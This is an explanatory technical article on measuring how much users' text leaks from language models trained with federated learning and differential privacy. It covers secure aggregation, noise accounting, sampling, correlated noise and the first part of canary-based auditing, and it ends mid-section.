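# Measuring how much user text leaks from language models trained with federated learning and differential privacy

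## How language models are trained on users' text, and what differential privacy promises

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that stays where people produced it. Clients, which may be phones or whole organisations such as hospitals, each compute changes to a shared model from their own data and send only those changes to a central server, which combines them. Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much the outcome of a computation may depend on any one person's data. Developers use the two together to train language models on text that people would not want to hand over, such as what they type on a phone. Neither technique eliminates leakage. Federated learning keeps the raw text off the central server, but the trained model can still reveal some of it, and DP limits how much. A tester can attack the model to measure how close the leakage comes to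 that limit.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words before it. Training adjusts the model's numerical parameters so that it gives higher probability to the words people actually wrote. The next word in a message is the correct prediction, so the text needs no separate labels. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with training language models on users' text in mind. They argued that people write chat messages very differently from Wikipedia articles, so a keyboard model trained on public text learns the wrong kind of language. The text that users type is better suited to training such a model, but it includes sensitive material such as passwords.

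### One round of federated averaging

Suppose a company wants a next-word model for its keyboard. At the start of each round, the server picks a random group of phones that are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi, and sends each one the model's current parameters and a small training program. One phone holds the message "running late, see you at the station". The program feeds the model everything up to "the", checks the probability the model assigned to "station", and computes the gradient, a list of how a small change in each parameter would alter the error. It then adjusts each parameter slightly to lower the error. It repeats this on small batches of the phone's text, possibly going through all the text several times. Finally, it subtracts the original parameters from the new ones, and the phone sends the difference, called the client update, back to the server.

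The server averages the updates and adds the result to the old model. In the original algorithm each client counts in proportion to its amount of text:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the parameters at the start of round $t$, $\Delta_k$ for the update from client $k$, $n_k$ for the number of training examples on that client, and $n$ for the total across the group. An update from a phone with 300 examples gets three times the weight of an update from a phone with 100. The new parameters then go out to another group of phones.

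Averaging separately trained models doesn't always work. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. The average of the two performed badly when they had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it did better than either network on the full training set. Federated averaging relies on the second case, since every client in a round starts from the same model. Phones do much of the training to reduce communication, and the method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than one in which clients send back a single gradient per round.

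### Phones, organisations and simulations

The same algorithm runs in very different settings. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) calls training across phones "cross-device". It gives typical figures of a million to ten billion devices in the population, 50 to 5,000 devices in each round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. A given phone will probably take part only once. The server cannot contact a specific phone, and 5% or more of the phones in a round drop out because they are unplugged or lose wi-fi.

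In cross-silo training, the participants are organisations such as hospitals or banks, typically between 2 and 100. Each is nearly always online, has an identity the server can address, and may contribute to every round. Each also holds text about many people, so hiding whether a hospital took part differs from hiding whether one patient's notes were used.

Few researchers have a fleet of phones, so much of the research simulates one. Researchers take a dataset that is already in a data centre, sort it by author, and run federated averaging as if each author were a client. This makes privacy easier to test, because the experimenter sees every update, knows exactly who was in the training data, and can repeat the training with one person removed. But a simulation on public text is less informative about a live system, where phones come and go and nobody can look at the data. Live systems are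 also limited in the size of model they can train. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Google, reported that production systems could reliably train models with millions of parameters, while large language models had hundreds of billions. The main obstacle had become the phones' memory and computing power.

### Why text can leak although it never leaves the device

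An update is computed from a user's text, and in a language model some of that text can be easy to recover. Many models store a separate row of parameters for each word in the vocabulary and use that row only when the word appears in the input. The gradient for the "chemotherapy" row, for example, is zero unless someone typed "chemotherapy" on the phone. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) noted in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* that anyone who inspects the non-zero entries of such an update can read off the set of words the user recently typed. Recovering the order of the words takes more work, but the words alone may be sensitive.

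The standard answer to this problem is secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that gives the server the sum of the updates while hiding each one. In the basic version, every pair of phones agrees on a random number for each parameter. One phone adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, with the arithmetic wrapping around at a fixed limit. Suppose the limit is 100, two phones hold the values 7 and 12, and their shared random number is 58. The first sends 65. The second sends 12 − 58, which wraps around to 54. Each number looks random to the server, but their sum wraps around to 19, which is 7 + 12. If a phone drops out, its random numbers don't cancel, so each phone first splits its secrets into pieces and distributes them among the others, and enough remaining phones can together rebuild what is missing. Each phone also adds a private random number to each parameter, which keeps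 its update hidden if the server falsely claims that the phone dropped out. The protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues tolerated the loss of up to a third of the users, and for about a thousand users with a million parameters, each phone sent 1.73 times as much data as it would have sent unprotected.

After secure aggregation, the server can tell that someone in the group typed "chemotherapy", but not who. How well this protects the user depends on the size of the group and on how much information the server already has about the others. Secure aggregation does not reduce what the finished model memorises from users' messages, because the same sum still goes into the parameters. Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues (2023), in *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning*, note that keeping data on the device and hiding individual updates both minimise the data exposed to the server,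 but neither can rule out that someone learns private information by querying the final model. This risk is rather direct with language models because they produce text. Miranda, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models*, warn that such a model may unintentionally disclose memorised private data at any moment.

Britain's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit also warns developers, in *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), that federated learning does not stop personal information from leaking through the output. It asks them to assess what an attacker could learn from a single client update. In their joint *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025), the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) and its European Union counterpart advise against assuming that either the updates or the resulting models are anonymous. They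 are less concerned about the updates than the word-list example might suggest, because reconstruction is complicated and works for only a fraction of the training data, depending on the set-up.

### Clipping and noise

DP federated averaging limits how much any client can change the finished model. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues built it in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) by adding two operations to the round described above.

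Clipping comes before the averaging. Treat an update as an arrow in a space with one dimension per parameter. If the arrow is longer than a fixed maximum $C$, the clipping norm, the client shortens it to that length and leaves its direction alone:

$$\tilde\Delta_k = \Delta_k \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\right)$$

With a clipping norm of 15, an update of length 60 shrinks to a quarter of its size and an update of length 10 stays the same. This puts a known limit on the size of each client's update. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) explains that a neural network's gradients have no natural upper limit. Without a limit, no fixed amount of noise would be enough to cover every possible client. Clipping alone hides nothing, since a shortened update keeps its direction, which still reflects the same words.

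Then comes the noise. The server, in the simplest arrangement, adds to each parameter of the summed updates a random number from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) centred on zero, and divides by the expected number of clients $m$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_k \tilde\Delta_k + \mathcal{N}(0,\ \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

The last term adds independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every parameter. The noise multiplier $\sigma$ is the ratio of this standard deviation to the largest contribution a client can make. At a noise multiplier of 1, adding or removing one person shifts the sum by at most one standard deviation of the noise, so an attacker who looks at a single round has to distinguish between two heavily overlapping bell curves.

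The total noise does not grow with the number of clients, so averaging over a larger group leaves less noise in the result. With a clipping norm of 15 and a noise multiplier of 1, the noise on each parameter of the average has a standard deviation of 15/5,000, or 0.003, when 5,000 users take part in the round, and 0.15 when 100 do. McMahan and colleagues used 5,000 users per round and a standard deviation of 0.003 in their 2017 experiments, in a simulation with 763,430 users. Their small next-word model predicted the right word 17.49% of the time, compared with 17.62% for the same model trained without clipping or noise, but private training took about 60 times as much computation. The clipping norm also needs tuning, because a low value distorts many updates and a high one requires more noise.

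### The definition

Clipping and noise are the means. The guarantee they deliver has an exact statement. Let $M$ be the training procedure with all its randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ only in that one of them lacks one person's data. The procedure satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

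The inequality must hold whether the person is added or removed. The datasets are fixed, and the probabilities come only from the random choices made in training. Some guarantees cover a single text rather than everything a person wrote, which is a much weaker protection for someone who types thousands of messages.

$S$ can be any collection of models, such as all those that complete "Alice's door code is" with the right digits. Suppose that training without Alice's messages produces such a model by luck once in ten thousand runs. At an epsilon of 1, training with her messages can produce one at most about 2.7 times in ten thousand, plus delta. At an epsilon of 5, the limit is about 148 times in ten thousand, plus delta, because $e^5$ is about 148.

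Delta allows for rare failures. Ponomareva and colleagues describe the worst mechanism that the definition permits, which has probability delta, for each person in the data, of producing an output that would be possible only if that person's data were included. With $n$ people, the expected number of people exposed is $\delta n$, so developers should choose a delta far below $1/n$. The 2017 keyboard-style model used a delta of $10^{-9}$, so even under this worst mechanism, the expected number exposed among its 763,430 people would be less than 0.001. With Gaussian noise, protection weakens gradually rather than failing all at once.

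Nobody can weaken the guarantee by prompting the model, running statistical tests on it or processing it further, unless they go back to the private data. An attack that exceeds the bound by more than chance would therefore mean that the proof, the code or the assumptions are wrong. But DP does not stop people from drawing conclusions about Alice that they could have drawn without her data. If a model learns from everybody else that people in Alice's town use a certain slang word, it will predict that she uses it too.

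### Guessing whether Alice took part

Differential privacy can be defined equivalently in terms of an attacker who looks at the trained model and must decide whether Alice's text was in the training data. The attacker can err by answering "yes" when it was absent (a false positive) or "no" when it was present (a false negative). *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* calls these errors false alarms and missed detections.

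To get from the definition to these errors, let $S$ be the set of models for which the attacker answers "yes". The chance of a correct "yes" is the probability of landing in $S$ with Alice's data, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the probability of landing there without it. The definition caps the correct "yes" at $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the FPR, plus delta. Running the same argument on the models that lead to a "no" gives a matching limit for the false negative rate (FNR). *Modulated learning for private and distributed regression with just a single sample* (2026) sets out the pair:

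$$e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \text{FNR} \ge 1-\delta, \qquad \text{FPR} + e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FNR} \ge 1-\delta$$

So the attacker cannot make both errors small at once. If we ignore delta, an attacker who tolerates false accusations in 1% of cases detects at most 2.7% of the people who really took part when epsilon is 1, which is hardly better than accusing 1% at random. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, call any such test essentially powerless when epsilon and delta are small. When epsilon is 5, the inequalities permit a detection rate of 99.3% at the same 1% of false accusations. The limit becomes restrictive only if the attacker tolerates far fewer false accusations. With one in a thousand, detection cannot exceed about 15%.

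### The odds at an epsilon of 5

Error rates don't account for what the attacker believed before seeing the model. By Bayes' rule, the attacker's odds that Alice's data was used in training equal the odds before seeing the model multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more likely that model is with Alice's data than without it. *What does ε-differential privacy mean?* identifies it as the quantity that DP caps at $e^{\varepsilon}$.

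The blogger Ted, in *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, applies this to an attacker with a 10% suspicion that a target is in the data. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Multiply by 148.4 and the odds become 16.5 to 1. Converted back, that is 16.5/17.5, or about 94%. The same calculation for other starting points and other values of epsilon gives the highest suspicion each guarantee allows:

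| Epsilon | Starting at 1% | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 23% | 73% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 45% | 88% |
| 5 | 60% | 94% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 99.96% | 99.995% |

These ceilings are exact when delta is zero. When delta is positive, a model can raise the odds above them, but the probability of going far above them is small and shrinks with delta.

The bottom rows are troubling because Ponomareva and colleagues report that deep-learning practice usually accepts an epsilon of up to 10. Such a guarantee allows an attacker to go from a faint suspicion to near certainty, but that does not mean any attacker can. The bound has to hold for the most exposed person in the least favourable dataset. It also has to hold against an attacker who, as Andrew and colleagues explain, knows every other user's data, every detail of the algorithm except the noise values, and every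 intermediate version of the model. A stranger typing prompts into a finished keyboard model has almost none of that information. How much of the permitted 94% such a stranger could reach cannot be calculated from the formula and has to be measured by attempting attacks.

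## Stating the guarantee: whose text, which attacker, how much noise

A tester who attacks a model needs to know exactly what its developers guaranteed in order to tell whether a successful attack contradicts the guarantee or falls outside it. Knowing epsilon is not enough, because an epsilon of 5 can represent very different degrees of protection. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) lists three things that a guarantee must specify: the privacy unit, the change that turns one dataset into its neighbour, and the mathematical measure of how similar the two outputs are. The tester also needs to know who sees what during training and who adds the noise.

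### One person, 200 messages

Suppose Alice has typed 200 messages, and a developer trains a model on them with an example-level epsilon of 1. This guarantee compares training on all 200 messages with training on 199. If Alice sent her door code once, the guarantee limits how much the model reveals about it. If she sent the code to five people, removing one message leaves four copies in the training data, so the single-message limit no longer covers the code. It is even easier for an attacker to learn whether Alice took part at all, because that comparison is between 200 messages and none.

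A bound for that comparison follows from removing the messages one at a time. Each removal can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, and the factors multiply. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, use the resulting rule, group privacy. If training satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-DP for single examples, then a person with $k$ examples has a guarantee of

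$$\left(k\varepsilon,\ \ \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\right)$$

For Alice, the epsilon of 1 becomes 200. Her delta is far above 1 for any realistic starting value, and since delta limits a probability, a value above 1 rules nothing out. To give her an epsilon of 5 this way, the developer would need a per-message epsilon of 0.025 and a per-message delta about 5,800 times smaller than her final delta. Tighter rules exist for particular training algorithms, but their guarantees also weaken as the number of messages grows.

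In real text collections, some people contribute far more than others. In the Enron emails that Chua and colleagues used, the median sender had 2 training records and the busiest had 5,049, so one example-level epsilon protected these two people very differently. They tested two ways of giving every sender the same guarantee. The developer can keep at most $k$ records per sender and apply a group privacy rule, or average the gradients from a sender's records and clip the average, so that any number of emails counts as one contribution. Uniform protection made predictions much worse in these experiments with a small GPT-2 model. With ten randomly chosen emails per sender and group privacy, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 19.5 without noise to 28.5 at a user-level epsilon of 8, and to 35.2 at an epsilon of 1.

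Federated averaging suits user-level protection because a phone combines all its text into one update before clipping, as McMahan and Thakurta (2022) point out in *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees*. *DP-LAC* (2026), which proposes a way to adapt the clipping norm during federated fine-tuning, still treats clipping updates and adding noise as the standard algorithm. But the Google keyboard model that McMahan and Thakurta describe counts each device as a separate user, so someone who types on a phone and a tablet contributes twice and has weaker protection than the stated figure. Text also counts as the data of whoever contributed it, even when it is about someone else, so Alice's address is part of Bob's data if Bob types it.

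The noise needed for a given epsilon also depends on how neighbouring datasets are defined. If one dataset lacks Alice's update, the clipped sum differs by at most one clipping norm. If the definition instead replaces her update with somebody else's, the two updates may point in opposite directions, so the sum can differ by two clipping norms and the same epsilon requires twice as much noise. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a variant that replaces a device's contribution with zeros, which keeps the number of participants fixed and avoids the doubling.

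### What the attacker sees

The next table orders attackers by what they see, starting with the most revealing material.

| What the attacker sees | Who could be in this position | Which formal bound applies |
|---|---|---|
| Single client updates | A server operator without secure aggregation | Only a bound based on noise that each device adds itself |
| The noisy sum of a round | A server operator with secure aggregation, if the devices supply the noise | The bound for one round, or for the whole training if the operator sees every round |
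| All intermediate models | Someone who controls phones that join many rounds | The bound for the whole training |
| Final weights | Anyone who extracts the model from an app | The same bound, though it may be far from tight |
| Model outputs only | A user who types prompts | The same bound, for any number of prompts |
| Synthetic text only | Someone who receives text that the model generated | The same bound, for any amount of text |

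Single updates are at the top because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct a user's text from them. Andrew and colleagues argue that someone who controls several participating phones could collect some or all of the intermediate models, as the standard proofs assume. They consider it realistic to assume that an attacker has only the final model when a company simulates federated learning in its own data centre and discards the intermediate versions, or when secure hardware hides those versions from the participants.

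The last three rows rely on the post-processing rule, under which nobody can weaken the guarantee without using the private data again. Generating synthetic text from a finished model satisfies this rule if the prompts are public. If a company prompts the model with users' real messages to get more realistic text, the output depends on the private data a second time, and the bound from training no longer covers it.

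### Who adds the noise

Noise protects people only against attackers who see the data after the noise is added. In the simplest arrangement, central noise, the server receives the clipped updates and adds noise to their sum. This protects Alice against people who later attack the model, but not against the server's operator. Secure aggregation hides her individual update from the operator, who still sees the sum before the noise is added. Xu and colleagues combined the two techniques for two of their keyboard models, and state that their guarantee assumes central noise and an "honest-but-curious" server, meaning that the operator follows the protocol but may study everything that arrives.

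With local noise, each phone adds enough noise to hide its own update before sending it, so Alice needs to trust only her own phone. But the noise from all the phones accumulates. If 6,500 phones each add noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{6{,}500}\,\sigma C$, about 81 times what a server would have added.

Distributed noise avoids most of this drawback. Each of the 6,500 phones adds noise with only 1/81 of the required standard deviation. That would hide very little on its own, but secure aggregation ensures that the server sees only the total, which contains exactly as much noise as in the central case. *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning* (Hartmann and Kairouz, 2023) reports that Google used this method to train the models that help Android users select text. The guarantee covered an honest-but-curious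 server, though with a formal epsilon in the hundreds.

A malicious operator could still get around it, as Hartmann and Kairouz describe, by manipulating the exchange of cryptographic keys or by adding fake clients that supply no noise. If 6,499 of the 6,500 participants were fake, the operator could subtract their known updates, leaving Alice's update with 1/81 of the intended noise.

| Where the noise is added | People who attack the model | Honest-but-curious server | Malicious server |
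|---|---|---|---|
| On each device, enough for one update | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| On each device, in shares, inside secure aggregation | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| By the server | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Clients can also break the rules. With central noise, a tampered phone that sends an overlong update or joins too often loses its own protection but does not weaken Alice's, because her bound already allows for the worst possible data from everyone else. With distributed noise, every phone that leaves out its share reduces the noise that hides Alice. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (Talwar, Jina and colleagues at Apple, 2024) therefore requires a minimum number of clients that follow the protocol. Even then, only the noise added by other clients helps protect Alice.

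A paper may use the term "distributed differential privacy" for a design with local noise. In *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026), each client adds local noise to its update and then splits the noisy update among several servers. A tester should therefore check how much noise each device adds. Another option is to keep central noise but run the server's code in a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware that shields the computation from the machine's operator, as in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026).

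### How much noise gives which epsilon

Consider a single release: the server adds up one round of clipped updates, adds Gaussian noise and publishes the result. Alice's presence shifts the sum by at most $C$, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma C$, so the shift in standard deviations is at most

$$\mu = \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

This is the $\mu$ of Gaussian DP. Telling whether Alice took part is no easier than telling whether a single draw came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean $\mu$, both with standard deviation 1. The clipping norm cancels out, so the guarantee depends only on the noise multiplier $\sigma$.

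One value of mu corresponds to a whole curve of epsilon and delta pairs. With $\Phi$ as the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below its argument, the curve is

$$\delta = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{2}-\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}\right) - e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu}{2}-\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}\right)$$

Andrew and colleagues give three reference points for a delta of $10^{-6}$:

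| Noise multiplier | Mu | Epsilon at delta $10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 1.85 | 10 |
| 1.54 | 0.65 | 3 |
| 4.22 | 0.24 | 1 |

These values are useful for checking an auditing tool because the correct answer is known exactly. They also show that we can learn little about a full training run from the noise multiplier alone, since the server publishes thousands of such sums during the run.

### Adding up the rounds

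Composition is the calculation of the total privacy loss over several releases. The crude method adds the epsilons. If Alice takes part in 100 rounds with a noise multiplier of 4.22, each round has an epsilon of 1 and the total is 100. This is far too pessimistic, since the noise is drawn afresh each time and an attacker will rarely be lucky in every round. For Gaussian noise, the squares of the mu values add up instead, so $k$ rounds give

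$$\mu_{\text{total}} = \frac{\sqrt{k}}{\sigma}$$

A hundred rounds multiply mu by 10, from 0.237 to 2.37. At a delta of $10^{-6}$, this corresponds to an epsilon of about 13.5.

Here $k$ counts only the rounds in which Alice takes part. Her update in round 5 also changes the model from which every later phone starts, and so affects their updates. Pillutla and colleagues prove that with Gaussian noise this indirect influence does not increase the bound, because the later phones only receive a model that already contains the noise. If each client takes part exactly once, as in the main language-model experiment of Andrew and colleagues, the bound for all 2,048 rounds equals the bound for a single release.

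The same arithmetic gives a more precise answer for Alice's 200 messages. Suppose the developer clips each message's gradient separately, uses each message once, and adds enough noise for an example-level epsilon of 1. Alice's user-level epsilon then depends on how her messages are spread across rounds, which the example-level epsilon doesn't show. If the messages fall into 200 different rounds, mu grows by a factor of $\sqrt{200}$ and her user-level epsilon is about 21. If they all fall into the same round, mu grows by a factor of 200 because their gradients may point in the same direction, and her user-level epsilon exceeds 1,300.

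Some published work omits this calculation. *FedMentor* (2025), which fine-tunes language models on mental-health text from several sources, acknowledges that it provides neither composition accounting across rounds nor attack-based tests. Its noise may well reduce leakage, but testers have no epsilon for the finished model to compare with an attack's results. Xu and colleagues stated their guarantee carefully but did not count the privacy loss from a modest number of trial runs for choosing training settings, although those runs also used people's data.

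### Why phones cannot be sampled at random

Random selection can reduce epsilon dramatically at no cost in accuracy. If the server picks each client with probability $q$ and keeps the selection secret, an attacker who finds no trace of Alice in a round cannot tell whether the noise hid her or she simply wasn't selected. For a step that satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-DP without sampling, Talwar and colleagues give the improved guarantee as

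$$\varepsilon' = \ln\!\left(1 + q\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\right), \qquad \delta' = q\,\delta$$

A 2% chance of selection reduces an epsilon of 1 to 0.034. This effect, called privacy amplification by sampling, applies in every round. Talwar and colleagues work through an example with 2,500 rounds, a noise multiplier of 5.1 and a delta of $10^{-8}$. With secret sampling at 2%, epsilon for the whole training run is about 0.8. Without amplification, and assuming a client might join every round, epsilon exceeds 100. If the calculation assumes that each client joins only about 2% of the rounds but that the attacker knows which ones, epsilon is about 8.3. The noise and the resulting model are the same in all three cases.

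A data centre can satisfy the conditions for amplification by drawing records with a random number generator, but a server training on phones cannot, because it can use only the phones that are available. Their number varies over the day, and the phones themselves initiate contact. McMahan and Thakurta give the example of a round that needs 1,000 devices when only 1,000 are available. The server must then take all of them, with no randomness, or stop training until more appear.

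The selection is also biased in practice. When Daly and colleagues trained a Japanese keyboard model on Google's older system, 35.5 million devices were available at some point during 38 days, but only 8.5 million contributed. Devices that were available often, or at unpopular times, were more likely to be selected, so a bound that assumed uniform sampling would have been wrong for this training run.

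Secrecy is a separate obstacle, because a server normally knows which phones it is talking to. Talwar and colleagues propose that each phone decide at random whether to contribute, and send its contribution through relays that conceal its identity. This requires at least two servers whose operators do not collude. Google's newer system collects encrypted training data before forming the rounds, which solves the availability problem. But its operator can still see which encrypted uploads go into each round, so Daly and colleagues claim no amplification. They suggest shuffling the uploads verifiably, or fetching more than a round needs so that the operator cannot tell which ones the program used.

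### Noise that cancels out

*Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2021) introduces DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader), an algorithm that gives useful privacy guarantees without random sampling. It relies on the fact that a model's parameters are its starting values plus the sum of all updates so far. Accuracy therefore depends mostly on the noise in this running total rather than in any single round.

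With independent noise, the total gets worse every round. After 2,000 rounds, its noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2{,}000}$, or about 45 times that of one round. Now suppose the server adds a random value $z_1$ in the first round, and in the second adds a fresh value $z_2$ but subtracts most of $z_1$. It continues in the same way, each time removing a fraction $\lambda$ of the previous round's value. After $t$ rounds the running total contains

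$$z_t + (1-\lambda)\,(z_1 + z_2 + \dots + z_{t-1})$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.978, only about 2% of each old value remains. Because the noise partly cancels across rounds, an attacker who sees every intermediate model can combine several rounds to remove some of the noise around Alice's update. To keep the same mu, the random values must be about 4.8 times as large here. Even so, a formula from Pillutla and colleagues gives a standard deviation of at most 6.7 in the running total over 2,000 rounds, compared with 45 for independent noise at the same level of privacy. The calculation assumes that each client takes part once.

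The original DP-FTRL arranges the cancellation with a binary tree. Its leaves are the rounds, and each node above them holds the sum of the two nodes below. The server adds noise to every node once. To obtain the total after seven rounds, it combines the node for rounds 1 to 4, the node for rounds 5 and 6, and the leaf for round 7, so the result contains three noise values instead of seven. Over 2,048 rounds, no total contains more than 11 noise values. But each update affects 12 nodes, so the noise must be large enough to hide it in all of them.

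Matrix-factorisation methods generalise this idea. Let the rows of $G$ be the clipped sums from each round, and let $A$ be the matrix that adds up all rows so far. The designer writes $A$ as a product $BC$ and releases

$$B\,(CG + Z) = AG + BZ$$

where $Z$ is independent Gaussian noise. The matrix $C$ determines how the rounds are mixed before the noise goes in, and hence how much noise Alice's privacy requires. Multiplying by $B$ afterwards is post-processing and costs no privacy, but it determines how much noise ends up in the running totals. A computer can therefore search for the pair that gives the least noise for a fixed guarantee. Setting $C$ to the identity matrix gives back independent noise.

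*Gradient Descent with Linearly Correlated Noise* (2023) notes that this framework includes the tree method and improves on it. In *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning*, Choquette-Choo, Pillutla and colleagues (2023) proved that correlated noise outperforms independent noise for linear regression, and supported this with deep-learning experiments. The advantage is clearest without amplification. Kairouz and colleagues found that DP-FTRL beat unamplified training at every privacy level they tested, but beat amplified training only at moderate to large epsilon. Independent noise may still be better when secret random sampling is possible and the target epsilon is small.

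These guarantees hold for any order of participation, even one that an attacker chooses, but they require a limit on how often each client joins. The accounting uses the maximum number of rounds per client and the minimum number of rounds between two times the same client joins. A longer gap helps because the noise around two updates that are far apart has less in common. Xu and colleagues enforced the gap with a timer on each phone. The number of devices limits how long the gap can be. With a million devices and 6,500 per round, the same device must return after at most 153 rounds on average.

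Daly and colleagues show how much the required noise depends on how often a device can appear in training and how far apart its appearances are. For 5,000 rounds of an English keyboard model, the older system allowed each device up to 8 appearances, at least 561 rounds apart. Planning the rounds on the server limited each device to 3 appearances, at least 1,822 rounds apart. This lowered the noise multiplier required for the same formal bound from 9.54 to 5.16.

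This accounting is easy to get wrong. Kairouz and colleagues corrected one of their theorems after publication. They had overlooked in the proof that a client who returns in a later pass through the data can contribute twice to the same node of the tree. The published bound was too small for that case, although the algorithm ran as described.

### Converting zero-concentrated DP into epsilon

Developers of keyboard models often report their guarantees as zero-concentrated DP (zCDP), with a single number called rho ($\rho$). The definition uses the likelihood ratio between training with and without Alice's data, but limits its average size instead of capping it outright. Draw a trained model at random from one of the two cases, and let $L$ be how many times more likely that model is in the other case. Training satisfies $\rho$-zCDP if, for every $\alpha > 1$ and whichever case the model comes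 from, the average of $L^{\alpha}$ over all such draws obeys

$$\mathbb{E}\,[L^{\alpha}] \le e^{\rho\,\alpha(\alpha-1)}$$

The number $\alpha$ is called the order, and a higher order gives more weight to the rare models that would reveal most about Alice. $\rho$ is convenient because it adds up over rounds. A single Gaussian release has $\rho = 1/(2\sigma^2) = \mu^2/2$.

McMahan and Thakurta report a rho of 0.81 for a Spanish next-word model that Google trained with DP-FTRL. Training took 2,000 rounds with 6,500 devices in each, and a device could take part at most once every 24 hours. To compare this guarantee with an attack, a tester usually needs an epsilon, and therefore has to choose a delta. A basic conversion that Kairouz and colleagues cite gives $\varepsilon = \rho\alpha + \ln(1/\delta)/(\alpha-1)$ for any order $\alpha$. Choosing the order that makes the result smallest yields

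$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho\,\ln(1/\delta)}$$

For a delta of $10^{-10}$, the logarithm is 23.03, and epsilon is $0.81 + 2\sqrt{18.65}$, or about 9.4. Talwar and colleagues give a tighter conversion:

$$\varepsilon = \rho\alpha + \frac{\ln(1/\delta) + (\alpha-1)\ln(1-1/\alpha) - \ln\alpha}{\alpha-1}$$

The best order is now about 6.1, and epsilon is 8.9. Both epsilons are valid upper bounds for the same model. A tester can get a slightly tighter bound by using the fact that the noise is Gaussian. A rho of 0.81 corresponds to a mu of 1.27, and the exact curve for Gaussian noise gives an epsilon of 8.55.

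The choice of conversion can distort comparisons. Xu and colleagues list several later keyboard models with a rho of 0.89 and an epsilon of 9.01, also at a delta of $10^{-10}$. These models appear to have a stronger guarantee than the Spanish model, with its epsilon of 9.4, even though their rho is higher. The 9.01 agrees with the exact Gaussian calculation, which gives a comparable figure of 8.55 for the Spanish model. Changing delta has an even larger effect. At a delta of $10^{-6}$, the simple formula converts the Spanish model's rho of 0.81 to an epsilon of 7.5.

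## Turning an attack's success into a measured epsilon

The inequalities that limit an attacker's error rates for a given epsilon can also be solved for epsilon. The measured epsilon is the smallest value that would have allowed an attack to do as well as it did. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between using this number to verify that an implementation keeps its stated guarantee and using it to estimate how much the implementation leaks to a realistic attacker. Verification requires a number that is very unlikely to be too high, whereas a good estimate can err in either direction.

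### From error rates to epsilon and mu

Testers usually use canaries, which are artificial texts or clients made for the test. They add some to the training data and hold out the rest. The attack gives each canary a score, such as how confidently the model predicts its words, and the tester guesses "in training" if the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose 300 of 1,000 canaries in the training data and 100 of 1,000 held-out canaries exceed the threshold. The false positive rate (FPR) is then 10% and the false negative rate (FNR) is 70%.

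Solving the two inequalities for error rates under DP gives

$$\varepsilon \ge \max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\text{FNR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}},\ \ \ln\frac{1-\text{FPR}-\delta}{\text{FNR}},\ \ 0\right\}$$

With a delta of $10^{-6}$, which is too small to matter here, the first term is $\ln(0.3/0.1)$, or 1.10, and the second is $\ln(0.9/0.7)$, or 0.25. The measured epsilon is therefore about 1.10. The corresponding formula for mu is

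$$\mu \ge \Phi^{-1}(1-\text{FPR}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{FNR})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. One held-out canary in ten scores above the threshold, which puts the threshold 1.28 standard deviations above the centre of the held-out scores. Seven planted canaries in ten score below it, so it lies 0.52 above the centre of theirs. The two centres are 0.76 apart, and that is the measured mu.

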